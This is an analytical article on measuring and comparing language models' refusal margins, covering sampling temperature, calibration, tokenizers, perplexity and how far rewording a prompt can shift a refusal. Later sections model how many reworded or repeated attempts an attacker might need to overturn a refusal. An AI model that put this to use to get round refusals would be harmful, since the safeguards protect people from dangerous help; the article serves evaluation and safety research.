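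Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards replies that earn a higher reward, adds another influence on scale. Developers often include a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from the starting model. For a one-token reply, the margin that best balances reward and penalty is

new margin = old margin + (reward for refusing − reward for complying) / β

Halving β doubles the shift even if the rewards stay the same, so two developers who value refusal equally could produce models with very different margins.

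### The temperature a model actually runs at

A researcher with a model's weights can set the temperature T, but someone who uses the model over the internet can only request one, and the request may have no effect. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) put 96 prompts such as "Name a tree" to 105 models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to the companies hosting each model, first requesting a temperature of 1 and then 0. At 0, a model should give nearly the same answer every time. The variety of answers fell as expected for 58 models but not for the other 47, which included every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onwards.

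The figure of 47 may overstate how many providers ignore the setting. Parikh counted a route as compliant if the number of distinct answers, divided by the number of runs, fell by at least 0.05, so a model that already gave the same answer every time at the higher temperature could not count as compliant. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found that a temperature of 0.8 best matched the spread of Claude 4.5 Haiku's answers to that of human answers, which suggests that the setting had some effect on that model. For Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, varying the temperature was either unsupported or not recommended, so the experimenters varied the amount of reasoning instead.

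A margin inferred from sampled replies can be badly wrong if the temperature is unknown. If two models both have a margin of 2, the one running at T = 0.5 would open with a refusal 98.2% of the time, and the one running at T = 1 would do so 88.1% of the time. Someone who assumed T = 1 for both would infer margins of 4 and 2.

Evaluators can use token probabilities instead of sampling if the provider returns them and says which temperature they reflect. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, point out that log-probabilities work as well as logits here, because the two differ only by a constant that cancels. But the OpenAI interface they used returned only the 20 most probable tokens. If "Sure" isn't among the 20, an evaluator can put a lower bound on the refusal margin but can't calculate it.

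### Refusals that change from one run to the next

Temperature also affects complete replies, not just the first token. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four models on 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and a similar collection, HarmBench. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five random seeds (the numbers that start the random sampling) at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or compliance. The label changed at least once across the 20 replies on 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model.

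Part of that comes from pooling temperatures. The following figures hold temperature fixed and show the percentage of requests on which the label changed across the five seeds:

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 12.0 | 7.8 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 15.4 | 17.6 | 13.9 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 | 18.6 | 16.8 |
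| 1 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 18.4 | 19.4 |

The ranking of the models by steadiness depends on the temperature. Llama is almost as steady as Gemma at T = 0 but the least steady of the four at T = 1. Qwen 3 moves from last place to second. Only Gemma keeps its rank, as the steadiest model at every temperature.

Under the m/T rule, with only two possible openings and a margin of 2, five draws would include both openings 47% of the time at T = 1 and 0.6% of the time at T = 0.3. With a margin of 6, the figure is about 1% even at T = 1. So most of the changes should come from requests with small margins, and a model with more of these requests, or with smaller logits in general, should lose more consistency as T rises. Larsen didn't measure logits, so this is only a plausible account of Llama's steep increase. It does fit a separate analysis of Llama, with another model as judge, in which requests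 for copyrighted text were by far the least stable and requests about self-harm the most stable.

Under the rule, there should be no changes at T = 0, but the table shows 5% to 12%. Larsen traces these changes to the hardware and the judge. Tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change the outcome of a close choice. At T = 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to 17.6% of requests, compared with 73.4% for Llama. The judge also sometimes gave different labels to identical replies, which alone accounted for at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 changes at T = 0.

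Consistency isn't the same as refusing. Gemma was the steadiest model overall and also refused least, at 78.5% of replies, while Qwen 3 refused 92.5%. The three-way labels also count a move from refusal to partial help as a change. Treating partial help as refusal reduces the average share of requests with any change across the 20 runs from 24.9% to 11.4%. All four models have between 7 and 12 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. (Repeated attempts at the same request are a separate matter, since a single compliant reply may be all an attacker needs.)

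### Calibration and how to measure it

If the size of a probability depends on training choices and a sampling setting, one remedy is to check it against how often the predicted event occurs. A model's probabilities are calibrated for an event if the event occurs as often as they indicate. For example, it should occur in about 80% of the cases where its probability is 0.8.

The usual summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. An evaluator sorts predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

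ECE = sum over bins of (n / N) × |observed frequency − average confidence|

where n is the number of predictions in the bin and N the total. Suppose a model makes 60 predictions at 0.95 confidence and gets 48 right, and 40 at 0.65 and gets 26 right. The first bin is off by 0.15 and the second by nothing, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. A low ECE doesn't make a score useful, though. A model that refuses 80% of requests, and attaches a refusal confidence of 0.8 to every one of them, has an ECE of zero and gives no information about which requests it will refuse.

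Temperature scaling is the simplest way to correct miscalibration. The evaluator takes examples with known outcomes, finds the T that makes those outcomes most probable, and divides all later logits by it. ECE and temperature scaling became standard after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) applied them to image and text classifiers. The fitted T corrects the probabilities the evaluator computes from the logits, and it needn't equal the temperature the model uses to generate replies.

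### Post-training and fitted temperatures

After pretraining, language models tend to be fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Later training often worsens their calibration, even when accuracy improves, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026). *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier work that identified instruction tuning and synthetic training data as the main causes. This matters for comparing refusals because models learn to refuse largely during the same stage of training.

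The type of post-training affects calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on identical data in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning, which uses cross-entropy on example answers, produced well-calibrated confidence and could restore calibration after reinforcement learning had damaged it. Reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, made calibration worse. This fits the loss formula above, since cross-entropy is lowest when probabilities match frequencies, whereas a reward for the better answer keeps favouring a higher probability past that point.

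But a reward can be designed to improve calibration. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trained OLMo-2-7B on a question-answering task with two different rewards. Rewarding only correctness gave 61.7% accuracy and an ECE of 0.38. Also rewarding calibrated confidence gave a much lower ECE of 0.09, with similar accuracy (61.3%). The model wrote out its confidence as a number, so the result doesn't bear directly on token probabilities. Before this training, the model had 16.4% accuracy and an ECE of 0.79, so even rewarding only correctness improved calibration on this task, probably because the model was so often wrong to begin with.

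Fitted temperatures show how much correction each model's token probabilities need. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, fitted them for six models on French multiple-choice questions:

| Model | Fitted T | ECE before fitting (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.15 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.22 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.82 | 3.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 2.03 | 24.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.89 | 16.4 |
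| Gemma-3-27B | 2.38 | 16.4 |

A T above 1 means the model was overconfident. With two possible answers, a raw score gap of 2 would correspond to 92% confidence for Qwen3-32B after correction and 70% for Gemma-3-27B. Yu and colleagues average the score over the tokens of an answer such as "A)", so some of this difference may come from the averaging if the two model families tokenize the answer differently.

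The correction also depends on the task. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports temperatures from 1.00 to 2.41 for a Llama, a Qwen and a Mistral model on three sets of questions, using seven measures of confidence. Qwen's temperature was the highest and Mistral's the lowest in all 21 combinations, so some stable difference between the models affects the temperature. But on one measure, Llama's temperature was 1.26 for one set of questions and 2.00 for another, a larger difference than the one between Llama and Qwen on either set. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, likewise argue that a temperature fitted in one domain doesn't carry over to others. They chose their four test models for being poorly calibrated, so their results don't show how common the problem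 is. Still, an evaluator shouldn't apply a temperature fitted on trivia to refusals.

Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) report the widest range of fitted temperatures, from 1.9 to 6.8, in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*. A raw probability of 0.99 becomes 0.92 at the lowest of these temperatures and 0.66 at the highest. They tested nine models as yes/no classifiers on three datasets, but only two, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o-mini, gave access to log-probabilities. The score was the probability of "Yes" or "No" as the first token, so the set-up is close to a refusal margin. Between 65% and 94% of cases had a confidence above 0.99.

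Crowding near 1 also makes many different cases tie when Sun and colleagues round scores to four decimal places, as an operator might. For GPT-4o-mini, a fixed set of thresholds could then automate at most 5% of cases at an error rate of 5%. After temperature scaling, it could automate 63% to 75%, because scaling spread the rounded scores out enough for the thresholds to separate them. Scaling didn't change the order of the cases and would have made no difference with unrounded scores. Refusal probabilities are at least as crowded. Li and Liu's median margins of 12.7 for Llama-3.2-1B and 14.8 for gemma-2-2b correspond to two-token probabilities that both round to 1.0000.

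### Which event should a refusal probability match?

In a yes/no test, confidence is the probability that the model's answer is correct. Refusal confidence could be the probability of any of several events, and a value that is calibrated for one can be badly wrong for another.

If a program samples at T = 1, the total probability of refusing first tokens is by definition the rate at which the model opens with one. Model A's 0.881 and model B's 0.998 are therefore both perfectly calibrated as predictions of how often each model opens with a refusal. Under greedy decoding, A opens with "Sorry" every time, so 0.881 is too low. Calibrating for a model's own openings requires only a correct record of the temperature, with no fitting. Calibrating for whole replies also requires data, because a reply can open with a refusal and go on to help.

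The comparison also depends on how refusal is defined. Gondil had four models predict their own refusals and counted partial refusals as refusals. On that definition, GPT-5.2 predicted its behaviour correctly 88.9% of the time and Llama 3.1 405B 80.0%. When only full refusals counted, GPT-5.2 fell to 56.8%, below Llama's 79.7%, because GPT-5.2 often declines part of a request and helps with the rest.

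Calibrating against a judge's verdict that refusing was right is closer to what people want from an aligned model, but it requires both harmful and harmless prompts. AdvBench contains only harmful requests, so refusing is always the right answer there. If a model's margins on such a set are all positive, the fitted temperature T shrinks towards zero, because any smaller T makes the correct outcomes more probable. The refusal probability would then be 1 for every request with a positive margin, including harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses.

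*RefusalBench* (2025) measures calibration for this type of event, though not for harmful requests. Its models answer questions from flawed source texts and should decline when the text can't support an answer. The ECE of their stated confidence was between 0.226 and 0.519 when they declined, and higher when they answered. For harmful requests, the correct response would depend on who judges it, so two developers with different policies would fit different temperatures to the same model.

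A refusal prevents harm only if the person would otherwise have used the answer to cause harm and couldn't get it elsewhere. Nobody observes whether both conditions hold for individual requests, and there seems to be no published attempt to calibrate refusal probabilities to harm prevented. A refusal confidence of 0.99 is therefore not evidence that the refusal has a 99% chance of preventing harm.

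A single temperature can't fit all of these events. Suppose a model's margin is 2 on a group of requests, and a panel thinks that 60% of them deserve refusal. Matching the model's own openings at T = 1 requires a probability of 0.88, while matching the panel requires dividing the margin by about 4.9 to get 0.60. Temperature can also be fitted to people's own answers. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) fitted temperatures to match the spread of human answers to test questions, and larger models needed higher ones. A model that is sure of the right answer may be well calibrated for correctness and still need a high temperature to resemble a group of people who often get it wrong.

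### What a shared event makes comparable

If two models are calibrated for the same event on the same population of prompts, their probabilities can be compared even when their vocabularies and logit scales differ. For example, the event might be that a specified judge labels the full reply a refusal. Among prompts where either model gives this event a probability of 0.9, the judge will label about nine in ten of that model's replies refusals. Raw margins lack this common scale because they aren't tied to observed frequencies.

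Comparing two models' calibrated refusal probabilities on one prompt doesn't show how much each will change when the prompt does. Suppose models C and D both have a calibrated refusal probability of 0.95 on some request, which is a log-odds of 2.9. When an attacker rewords the request, C's log-odds fall by 1, to a probability of 0.87, and D's fall by 5, to 0.11. Both models are still perfectly calibrated if C now refuses 87% of the time and D 11%, because calibration requires only that each probability match the refusal frequency for its own prompt. It doesn't limit how much that frequency can change between prompts.

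Yu and colleagues tested a much milder change than a deliberate attack on a refusal by adding typing errors to their French questions and removing accents. The fitted temperatures hardly changed (2.38 and 2.37 for Gemma-3-27B, for instance), and those fitted on clean text improved the average calibration on damaged text. But accuracy fell in all six models, and rescaling couldn't recover any of it because it never changes which answer comes first. Local shifts were also not visible in the average. Among Qwen3-14B's uncorrected answers with confidence between 0.4 and 0.5, average confidence was about 46% on both clean and heavily damaged questions, while accuracy was 51% on the clean ones and 34% on the damaged ones.

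Costa and colleagues asked 15 models to rate moral statements while playing 100 different characters, ten times per character. They scored how steady each model's ratings were when the prompt stayed the same and, separately, how much the ratings moved when the character changed. Steadiness differed by a factor of about 33 between models, and in the five OpenAI models with available log-probabilities it fell rapidly as temperature rose. Sensitivity to the character differed by a factor of only 1.6 and changed more moderately with temperature. The correlation between the two scores was −0.03, which suggests that a model's consistency on a fixed prompt is a poor guide to how it responds when someone changes the prompt. However, the study covered only 15 models and measured moral ratings instead of refusals, so the two properties could still be moderately related for refusals.

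## How do vocabularies and token lists change the number?

In the two-token example, models A and B both had a token for "Sorry" and a token for "Sure", so the margin compared the same two openings in each. Models from different developers rarely share a vocabulary. "Sorry" may be a single token in one model and two tokens in another. The probability of its first token is then the probability of the whole word in one model but only of its first piece in the other, even if the models' scales and temperatures match.

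### How a vocabulary cuts up a refusal

Each token stands for a sequence of bytes, the units in which computers store text; an unaccented English letter takes one byte. According to Pickled ML's *Finding Optimal Tokenizers* (2026), developers fix the vocabulary before training the model and typically look for one that covers a sample of the training data in as few tokens as possible. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token. Whether a refusing word gets its own token therefore depends on how common it is in that sample.

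A word can be split into tokens in more than one way. Pickled ML gives the example of "Queue", which could be "Q", "ue", "ue" or "Qu", "e", "ue". Similarly, one vocabulary might contain "Unfortunately" as a single token, while another might split it into "Un" and "fortunately". In the second vocabulary, the first-token logit is for "Un", which could also begin "Understood". If a model's tokens were single letters, "Sorry" and "Sure" would both start with "S", so the first-token margin between them would be exactly 0 on every prompt, however reliably the model refused.

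Vocabularies also differ in size. The developers' technical reports give 151,669 tokens for Qwen3, about 262,000 for Gemma 3, and about 128,000 each for Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Newer versions have their own tokenizers. *Token-space font compiler*, a tool for making fonts in which every token has the same width, offers separate tokenizers for Qwen 3.6, Gemma 4, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and four for OpenAI.

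Vocabulary size affects refusal confidence but has no direct effect on a margin, because the sum over the vocabulary cancels in the margin. If every token had the same logit, the log-probability of "Sorry" would be −11.8 in a vocabulary of 128,000 and −12.5 in one of 262,000, while the margin would be 0 in both. In *Zoom Consistency*, a paper on models that locate items in screenshots, Kim and Chelikavada (2026) state without testing it that log-probability scores depend on token count, temperature and vocabulary size, so each model needs its own calibration. For margins, the more important difference between vocabularies is which strings have tokens at all.

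### Spaces, capitals and apostrophes

A word with a leading space and the same word without one can be separate tokens, each with its own logit. In the GPT-5 tokenizer, for example, token 6602 is " token" with a leading space. "Sorry" and "sorry" can also be separate tokens. The variant a model is most likely to use at the start of a reply depends partly on the formatting just before it. An evaluator who looks up " Sorry" when the model is about to write "Sorry" may find a very low logit and wrongly infer that the model is unlikely to refuse.

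Apostrophes cause similar trouble. The straight and curly forms are different characters, so "can't" has at least two spellings that look almost the same but are tokenized differently. Many tokenizers also split the word into "can" and "'t", so "I can't help with that" and "I can help with that" first differ at the third token. Li and Liu's refusal list has an entry for "'t" alone, one for "Can't", and two for "can't" that look identical in print and may differ only in the apostrophe.

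Four of the list's 24 entries are whole phrases: "As an AI", "As a language model", "I am programmed" and "My purpose is to". Each would normally take several tokens, so a program that reads only the first position has to either drop them or keep just their first tokens, which would put "I" on the refusal list.

"I" is a particularly hard opening to classify because both "I'm sorry, but" and "I'd be happy to help" begin with it. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct starts about 88% of its refusals with "I can't", so how "I" is classified largely determines what that model's margin measures. If "I" is on neither list, the margin compares two openings that the model seldom uses when it refuses. If "I" is on the refusal list, a helpful reply that begins "I'd be happy" counts as a refusal.

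Li and Liu's results leave it unclear whether "I" was on their refusal list. In each of their three small models, including Llama-3.2-1B, at least 92.1% of first tokens were on the list. If Llama-3.2-1B phrases its refusals like the larger Llama model, "I" must have been on it. But most of the exceptions were replies that began with a longer phrase such as "I'm sorry, but", which suggests that "I" wasn't.

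Two models can have the same refusal margin but refuse at different rates if the token lists leave out a common opening such as "I". Suppose both models open with "I" 60% of the time, "Sorry" 25% and "Sure" 15%. With "I" on neither list, both have a margin of ln(25/15), or 0.51. But after "I", the first model refuses 95% of the time and the second 30%. If "Sorry" always leads to a refusal and "Sure" never does, the first model refuses 82% of the time overall and the second 43%.

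### Maximum, mean or log of the sum

Once an evaluator has chosen the lists, there are three common ways to reduce each one to a single number:

- the maximum, which is the highest logit on the list
- the mean, which is the average of the logits
- the log-sum, which is the logarithm of the summed exponentials

Li and Liu use the maximum, and Weng and colleagues use the log-sum. The choice matters most when one model has a single token for an opening and another spreads the same probability over several variants.

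Suppose one model has a single refusing token with a logit of 10. Another has four variants of it, such as different capitals and spacing, with logits of 8.61 each. Their total weights are almost the same, because exp(10) is about 22,026 and 4 × exp(8.61) is about 21,945. Both models also have one complying token with a logit of 8. If there are no other tokens, each model opens with a refusal 88% of the time at a temperature of 1. The first two columns below give the margins, and the last two give the margins after the evaluator adds a word that neither model would open with, at a logit of −5, to the refusal list.

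| Rule | One token | Four variants | One token, plus unused word | Four variants, plus unused word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 2.00 | 0.61 | 2.00 | 0.61 |
| Mean | 2.00 | 0.61 | −5.50 | −2.11 |
| Log-sum | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The maximum is 1.39 lower for the model with four equally likely variants, although both models refuse equally often. This gap is the natural logarithm of the number of equally likely variants, so it is 0.69 for two, 1.39 for four and 2.30 for ten.

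The mean has a worse problem, because adding a word with almost no probability makes both margins negative and reverses their order. Averaging logits amounts to taking the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities, so one very improbable token can greatly lower the mean. A long list of refusing words will therefore tend to have a low mean if the model never uses most of them, regardless of how often it refuses. As with the maximum, though, the mean's margin has the advantage of following the m/T rule exactly.

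The log-sum is the right measure for predicting how often sampled replies open with a listed refusal at T = 1, but it can mispredict greedy decoding. If the complying token's logit is 9 instead of 8, both models have a log-sum margin of 1 and refuse 73% of the time when sampling. Under greedy decoding, the model with one refusing token still refuses because that token's logit is 10, while the model with four variants complies because each variant's logit is below 9. The maximum predicts both outcomes correctly, with a margin of +1 for the first model and −0.39 for the second.

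The two models agree only at T = 1. At T = 2, with the complying token's logit back at 8, the model with one refusing token opens with a refusal 73% of the time, and the model with four variants does so 84% of the time. Higher temperatures favour the side with more tokens. An evaluator predicting sampled openings at another temperature should divide the logits by T before exponentiating and adding them.

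The log-sum also requires a check for duplicate tokens, which don't affect the maximum. If a program keeps only the first tokens of "As an AI" and "As a language model", both entries become "As", and counting it twice raises the refusal side by up to 0.69.

### How far the rule could move published margins

For a list of k tokens, the log-sum is between the maximum and the maximum plus ln k. Li and Liu's lists have 24 refusing and eight complying entries. If each entry is one distinct token, switching from the maximum to the log-sum could lower a margin by at most ln 8 (about 2.1) or raise it by at most ln 24 (about 3.2). The difference between two models' margins could therefore change by at most the sum of these, about 5.3.

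The same limits apply to medians, since every prompt's margin stays within them. Llama-3.2-1B's median of 12.7 is 11.2 above Qwen2.5-0.5B's 1.5, so it would still be higher under a different rule. Gemma-2-2b's median is only 2.1 above Llama's, so a different rule could reverse their order.

These limits apply only to how the listed tokens are combined. Adding a missing opening to the lists can change a margin by any amount. In the first invented example, where "Sure" had a logit of 12, adding "I" with a logit of 20 would raise the margin from 2 to 8.

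Using the same word lists for every model keeps the procedure uniform, but some models will use more of the words than others. Building a separate list from each model's own refusals captures more of those refusals, but the lists then differ in length and content. An evaluator can correct a log-sum for length by subtracting ln k, which turns the sum of probabilities into an average. This would lower every margin from Li and Liu's lists by ln 24 − ln 8, or 1.1, without changing any ranking. With separate lists, the same correction would bring back a version of the mean's problem, because padding one model's list with unused words would lower its margin.

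### Two orderings in one paper

Li and Liu measured the gap between refusing and complying tokens in two ways, and the model families came out in conflicting orders.

| | Base-and-aligned comparison | Comparison across sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing side | Highest of the 24 entries | "I'm sorry" |
| Complying side | Highest of the eight entries | Highest from another list, drawn from phrases that favour compliance |
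| Model sizes | 0.5 to 2 billion parameters | About 7 to 235 billion |
| Largest margin | gemma-2-2b, median 14.8 | Qwen |
| Smallest margin | Qwen2.5-0.5B, median 1.5 | Llama, at 2 to 4 |

Both the tokens and the model sizes changed, so the reversal can't be attributed to vocabulary alone. Li and Liu report that margins grow roughly in line with size within a model family, which could explain much of Qwen's rise from last place to first.

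Size is a poor explanation for Llama's fall. If the same growth with size held for the original lists, larger Llama models should have margins above the 1-billion-parameter model's 12.7, but the reported range is 2 to 4. This suggests that changing the tokens had a large effect, although the growth with size might also depend on the tokens. "I'm sorry" is also an odd reference for Llama, because the 3-billion-parameter model nearly always refuses with "I can't", and several phrases on the complying side, such as "I can provide information", also begin with "I". Scoring the same models with both sets of tokens would separate the effect of size from the effect of the tokens.

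Li and Liu advise interpreting the gap within a model, because its absolute size depends on how the evaluator builds the lists for each tokenizer. They depart from this advice in an appendix, where they describe Qwen's gap as markedly higher than Llama's and suggest that explaining the difference could help developers make smaller models with "tighter default alignment". The medians from their 24-entry list would have suggested the opposite conclusion about the two families.

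### Likelihood per byte

Some numbers derived from token probabilities can be compared across tokenizers. The main one is the likelihood of a whole text. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains it through file compression. If a model gives the next token a probability p, encoding that token takes −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of one half costs 1 bit, and one with a probability of one eighth costs 3. For a text of T tokens,

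total bits = sum of −log₂ p over all T tokens

loss = total bits / T

The loss is the cross-entropy described earlier, measured in bits and averaged over the tokens in the text. The total over all tokens is the smallest number of bits to which the model's predictions could compress the text, and practical methods come within a couple of bits of it on long texts. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 16 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 16 equally likely tokens.

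Because the loss is an average per token, it depends on how many tokens the tokenizer produces. Suppose two models score the same text of 1,000 bytes:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 200 | 250 |
| Loss (bits per token) | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Perplexity | 16 | 9.8 |
| Total bits | 800 | 825 |
| Bits per byte | 0.800 | 0.825 |

X predicts the text better, even though Y has the lower perplexity. Y's perplexity is lower because it averages the total loss over more tokens. Dividing by bytes instead removes this advantage, since the text has 1,000 bytes with any tokenizer.

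Bits per byte work as a common unit because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply to give the probability of the text, however it is split into tokens. The standard calculation slightly overstates the bits required because it counts only one split, while a model usually gives some probability to unusual splits of the same text, like the alternative split of "Queue".

### Comparing laboratories by perplexity

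In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic debated whether likelihood could serve as a shared measure for AI developers. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for using perplexity to compare models from different developers and to inform common safety standards. Pachocki also published OpenAI's measurements. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes them as covering 13 models since GPT-3.5, all scored on one fixed set of text from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training.

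Using the same text for every model makes their results easier to compare, but the models may still use different tokenizers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that OpenAI's perplexity figures may not correct for the switch from the cl100k tokenizer in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to o200k in GPT-4o.

A fairly small tokenizer effect could matter. Cotra and colleagues found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Suppose this value starts at 0.50 per token. If a new tokenizer covers the same text in 5% fewer tokens and the total bits stay the same, the value rises to 0.526, which would cancel more than a year of progress at the slower rate. But the value would shift only once, so the GPT-4o switch couldn't explain why the decline became about seven times faster in 2026.

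Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's own loss curve. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves can be compared, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. If both companies scored the same text and reported bits per byte, the heights would be comparable too.

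Outsiders can already do something similar for models with downloadable weights. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov calculated their perplexity on code, web text and other pretraining data, and got similar results with each. Among models whose base versions have the same perplexity, scores on a general capability index still rose over time, at 52% of the rate for the best open models. So a comparable measure of text prediction leaves out much of what makes one model more capable than another.

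Bits per byte leaves out even more of what determines refusals. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, during which models learn, among other things, to be harmless. Two base models could have identical bits per byte and then receive different safety training.

### Why a margin has no equivalent unit

Bits per byte have a common unit because both models must encode the same whole text, whose length in bytes doesn't depend on either vocabulary. A refusal margin compares alternative ways to start a reply. The listed openings don't form a single text that both models must encode, so there is no shared length to divide by.

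Dividing log-probabilities by length can reverse which response scores higher. Suppose a model gives a 40-byte refusal a log-probability of −8 and a 16-byte helpful opening −6. The helpful opening is more probable, by odds of about 7.4 to 1, but the refusal scores higher per byte, at −0.20 against −0.375. The per-byte score measures how predictable each wording is on average, which tends to favor longer wordings because their later words are easy to guess.

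Kim and Chelikavada found a shared unit for a different task. Their models click on a target in a screenshot, then click again on an enlarged view, and the distance of the second click from the centre of that view indicates confidence. All the models use the same grid of 1,000 by 1,000 units, so the distance doesn't depend on the tokenizer and can be compared across models. But it is a weak signal of whether a click is right, with an AUROC of only about 0.59 to 0.60 in the two models they tested.

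An evaluator can keep token boundaries from affecting a refusal margin by defining events in characters, such as a reply that begins with "I can't" or "Sorry". Calculating the probability of such an event requires summing the probabilities of all token sequences that spell one of those openings, which takes more than the first-position logits. The log-odds of two such events would have the same meaning across models with different vocabularies, at a stated temperature. The evaluator still has to choose which strings count as refusals, and a list that included "I'm sorry" but not "I can't" would greatly underestimate Llama's tendency to refuse.

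## Does a larger margin mean a refusal is harder to overturn?

Even with the strings and temperature fixed, a margin gives the odds that a response opens with a refusal for one exact wording of a prompt. Whether the model still refuses after someone rewords the prompt or adds text depends on both the margin and the model's sensitivity, which is how far the margin moves when the prompt changes.

### Dividing the margin by the sensitivity

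Suppose that a model's margin moves by at most L for each unit of change to the prompt. For a change of size d,

|new margin − old margin| ≤ L × d

A change of size d can lower the margin by at most L × d, so reversing a refusal with margin m requires a change of at least m / L. Suppose d is the number of words changed. If a model has a margin of 4 and an L of 0.5, reversing its refusal requires changing at least eight words. If another model has a margin of 12 and an L of 3, changing four words might be enough, even though its margin is three times as large.

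Multiplying every logit by c turns m into cm and L into cL, so the ratio m / L stays the same. This is why tripling a model's logits, as in the temperature example, doesn't make its refusals harder to overturn. The ratio is measured in words, so two models' ratios have the same unit even if their logits don't.

L is hard to find. Adding one word can make a harmful request harmless, as when "bomb" becomes "bath bomb", and a good model's margin should then drop below zero. L has to be large enough to cover that edit, so m / L is no more than one word and guarantees almost nothing. The bound is useful only if an evaluator restricts it to edits that keep the request harmful, and no complete list of those edits exists.

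Computing L exactly is also infeasible for many common networks. *Measuring Generalization with Optimal Transport* (2021) describes an estimate that takes less computation, the steepest slope found on the training examples. But the true L may be larger, and dividing the margin by too small a number makes a refusal look harder to overturn than it is.

### Normalised margins in image classifiers

Researchers have long divided margins by a measure of sensitivity when studying classifiers, where the margin is the score for the correct class minus the highest score for any other. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, trained an image network on photographs in ten classes, once with the correct labels and once with random ones. A network can memorise random labels, but they don't help it classify new photographs. The raw margins looked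 similar in both cases, so Bartlett and colleagues remarked that "margins alone do not seem to say much".

They then divided the margins by a number based on how much each layer of the network can stretch the difference between two inputs. (If one layer can at most double a difference and the next can at most triple it, the two together can multiply it by at most 6.) After this step, the network trained on correct labels had clearly larger margins than the one trained on random labels. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) shows why a step like this is necessary. Without it, anyone could enlarge a network's margins by scaling up its weights, which leaves every classification unchanged, and then claim that the larger margins guaranteed good results on new data.

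Later tests were less encouraging. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) used over 10,000 trained networks to compare more than 40 measures meant to predict accuracy on new data, and some failed surprisingly badly. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined 24 measures derived from that work and found none reliable in every setting, although some were reliable in most.

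Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022) set the margins directly in *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin*. They trained pairs of networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, one with correct labels and the other with random labels. The first reached 81% accuracy on new images, while the second got about 10%, no better than guessing. They gave the second network a much higher target margin, which made its normalised margins larger than the first's. They also produced "twin" networks with nearly the same normalised margins but different accuracy. In a standard training set-up, however, accuracy followed the normalised margin closely.

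So a normalised margin may be informative when comparing networks trained in the same way, but misleading when the training differs, as it does for refusal margins from two developers. Even a small difference in training can matter. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, changed only the optimiser, the rule that updates a network's weights. After the network had learned every training image, a measure that divides the size of the weights by the margin kept rising with one optimiser and fell with another, while accuracy on new images stayed similar. They suggest that the logits may keep growing after the classifications have stopped changing.

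These experiments measure accuracy on new images, not resistance to deliberate changes. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) is closer to the question about refusals. It describes an image classifier trained with a penalty on how steeply the loss changes with the pixels. With this penalty alone, the classifier reached 92% of the best available method's accuracy under attack, even though it never saw an attacked image in training. This suggests that reducing sensitivity is a large part of resisting attacks. The experiment doesn't completely separate the effect of sensitivity from that of margin, because the loss also becomes flatter as the margin grows.

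### Rare but very large shifts

L describes the worst possible change, and most rewordings change the margin far less. The chance that one attempt reverses a refusal is a more practical measure, and it depends on how the shifts in the margin are distributed. A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution (the bell curve).

Suppose model A has a margin of 4 and model B a margin of 8. Each attempt to overturn the refusal shifts the margin up or down at random. A's shifts follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and B's follow a Student t distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, which is also bell-shaped but has heavy tails. If the attempts are independent and each has a chance p of reversing the refusal, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

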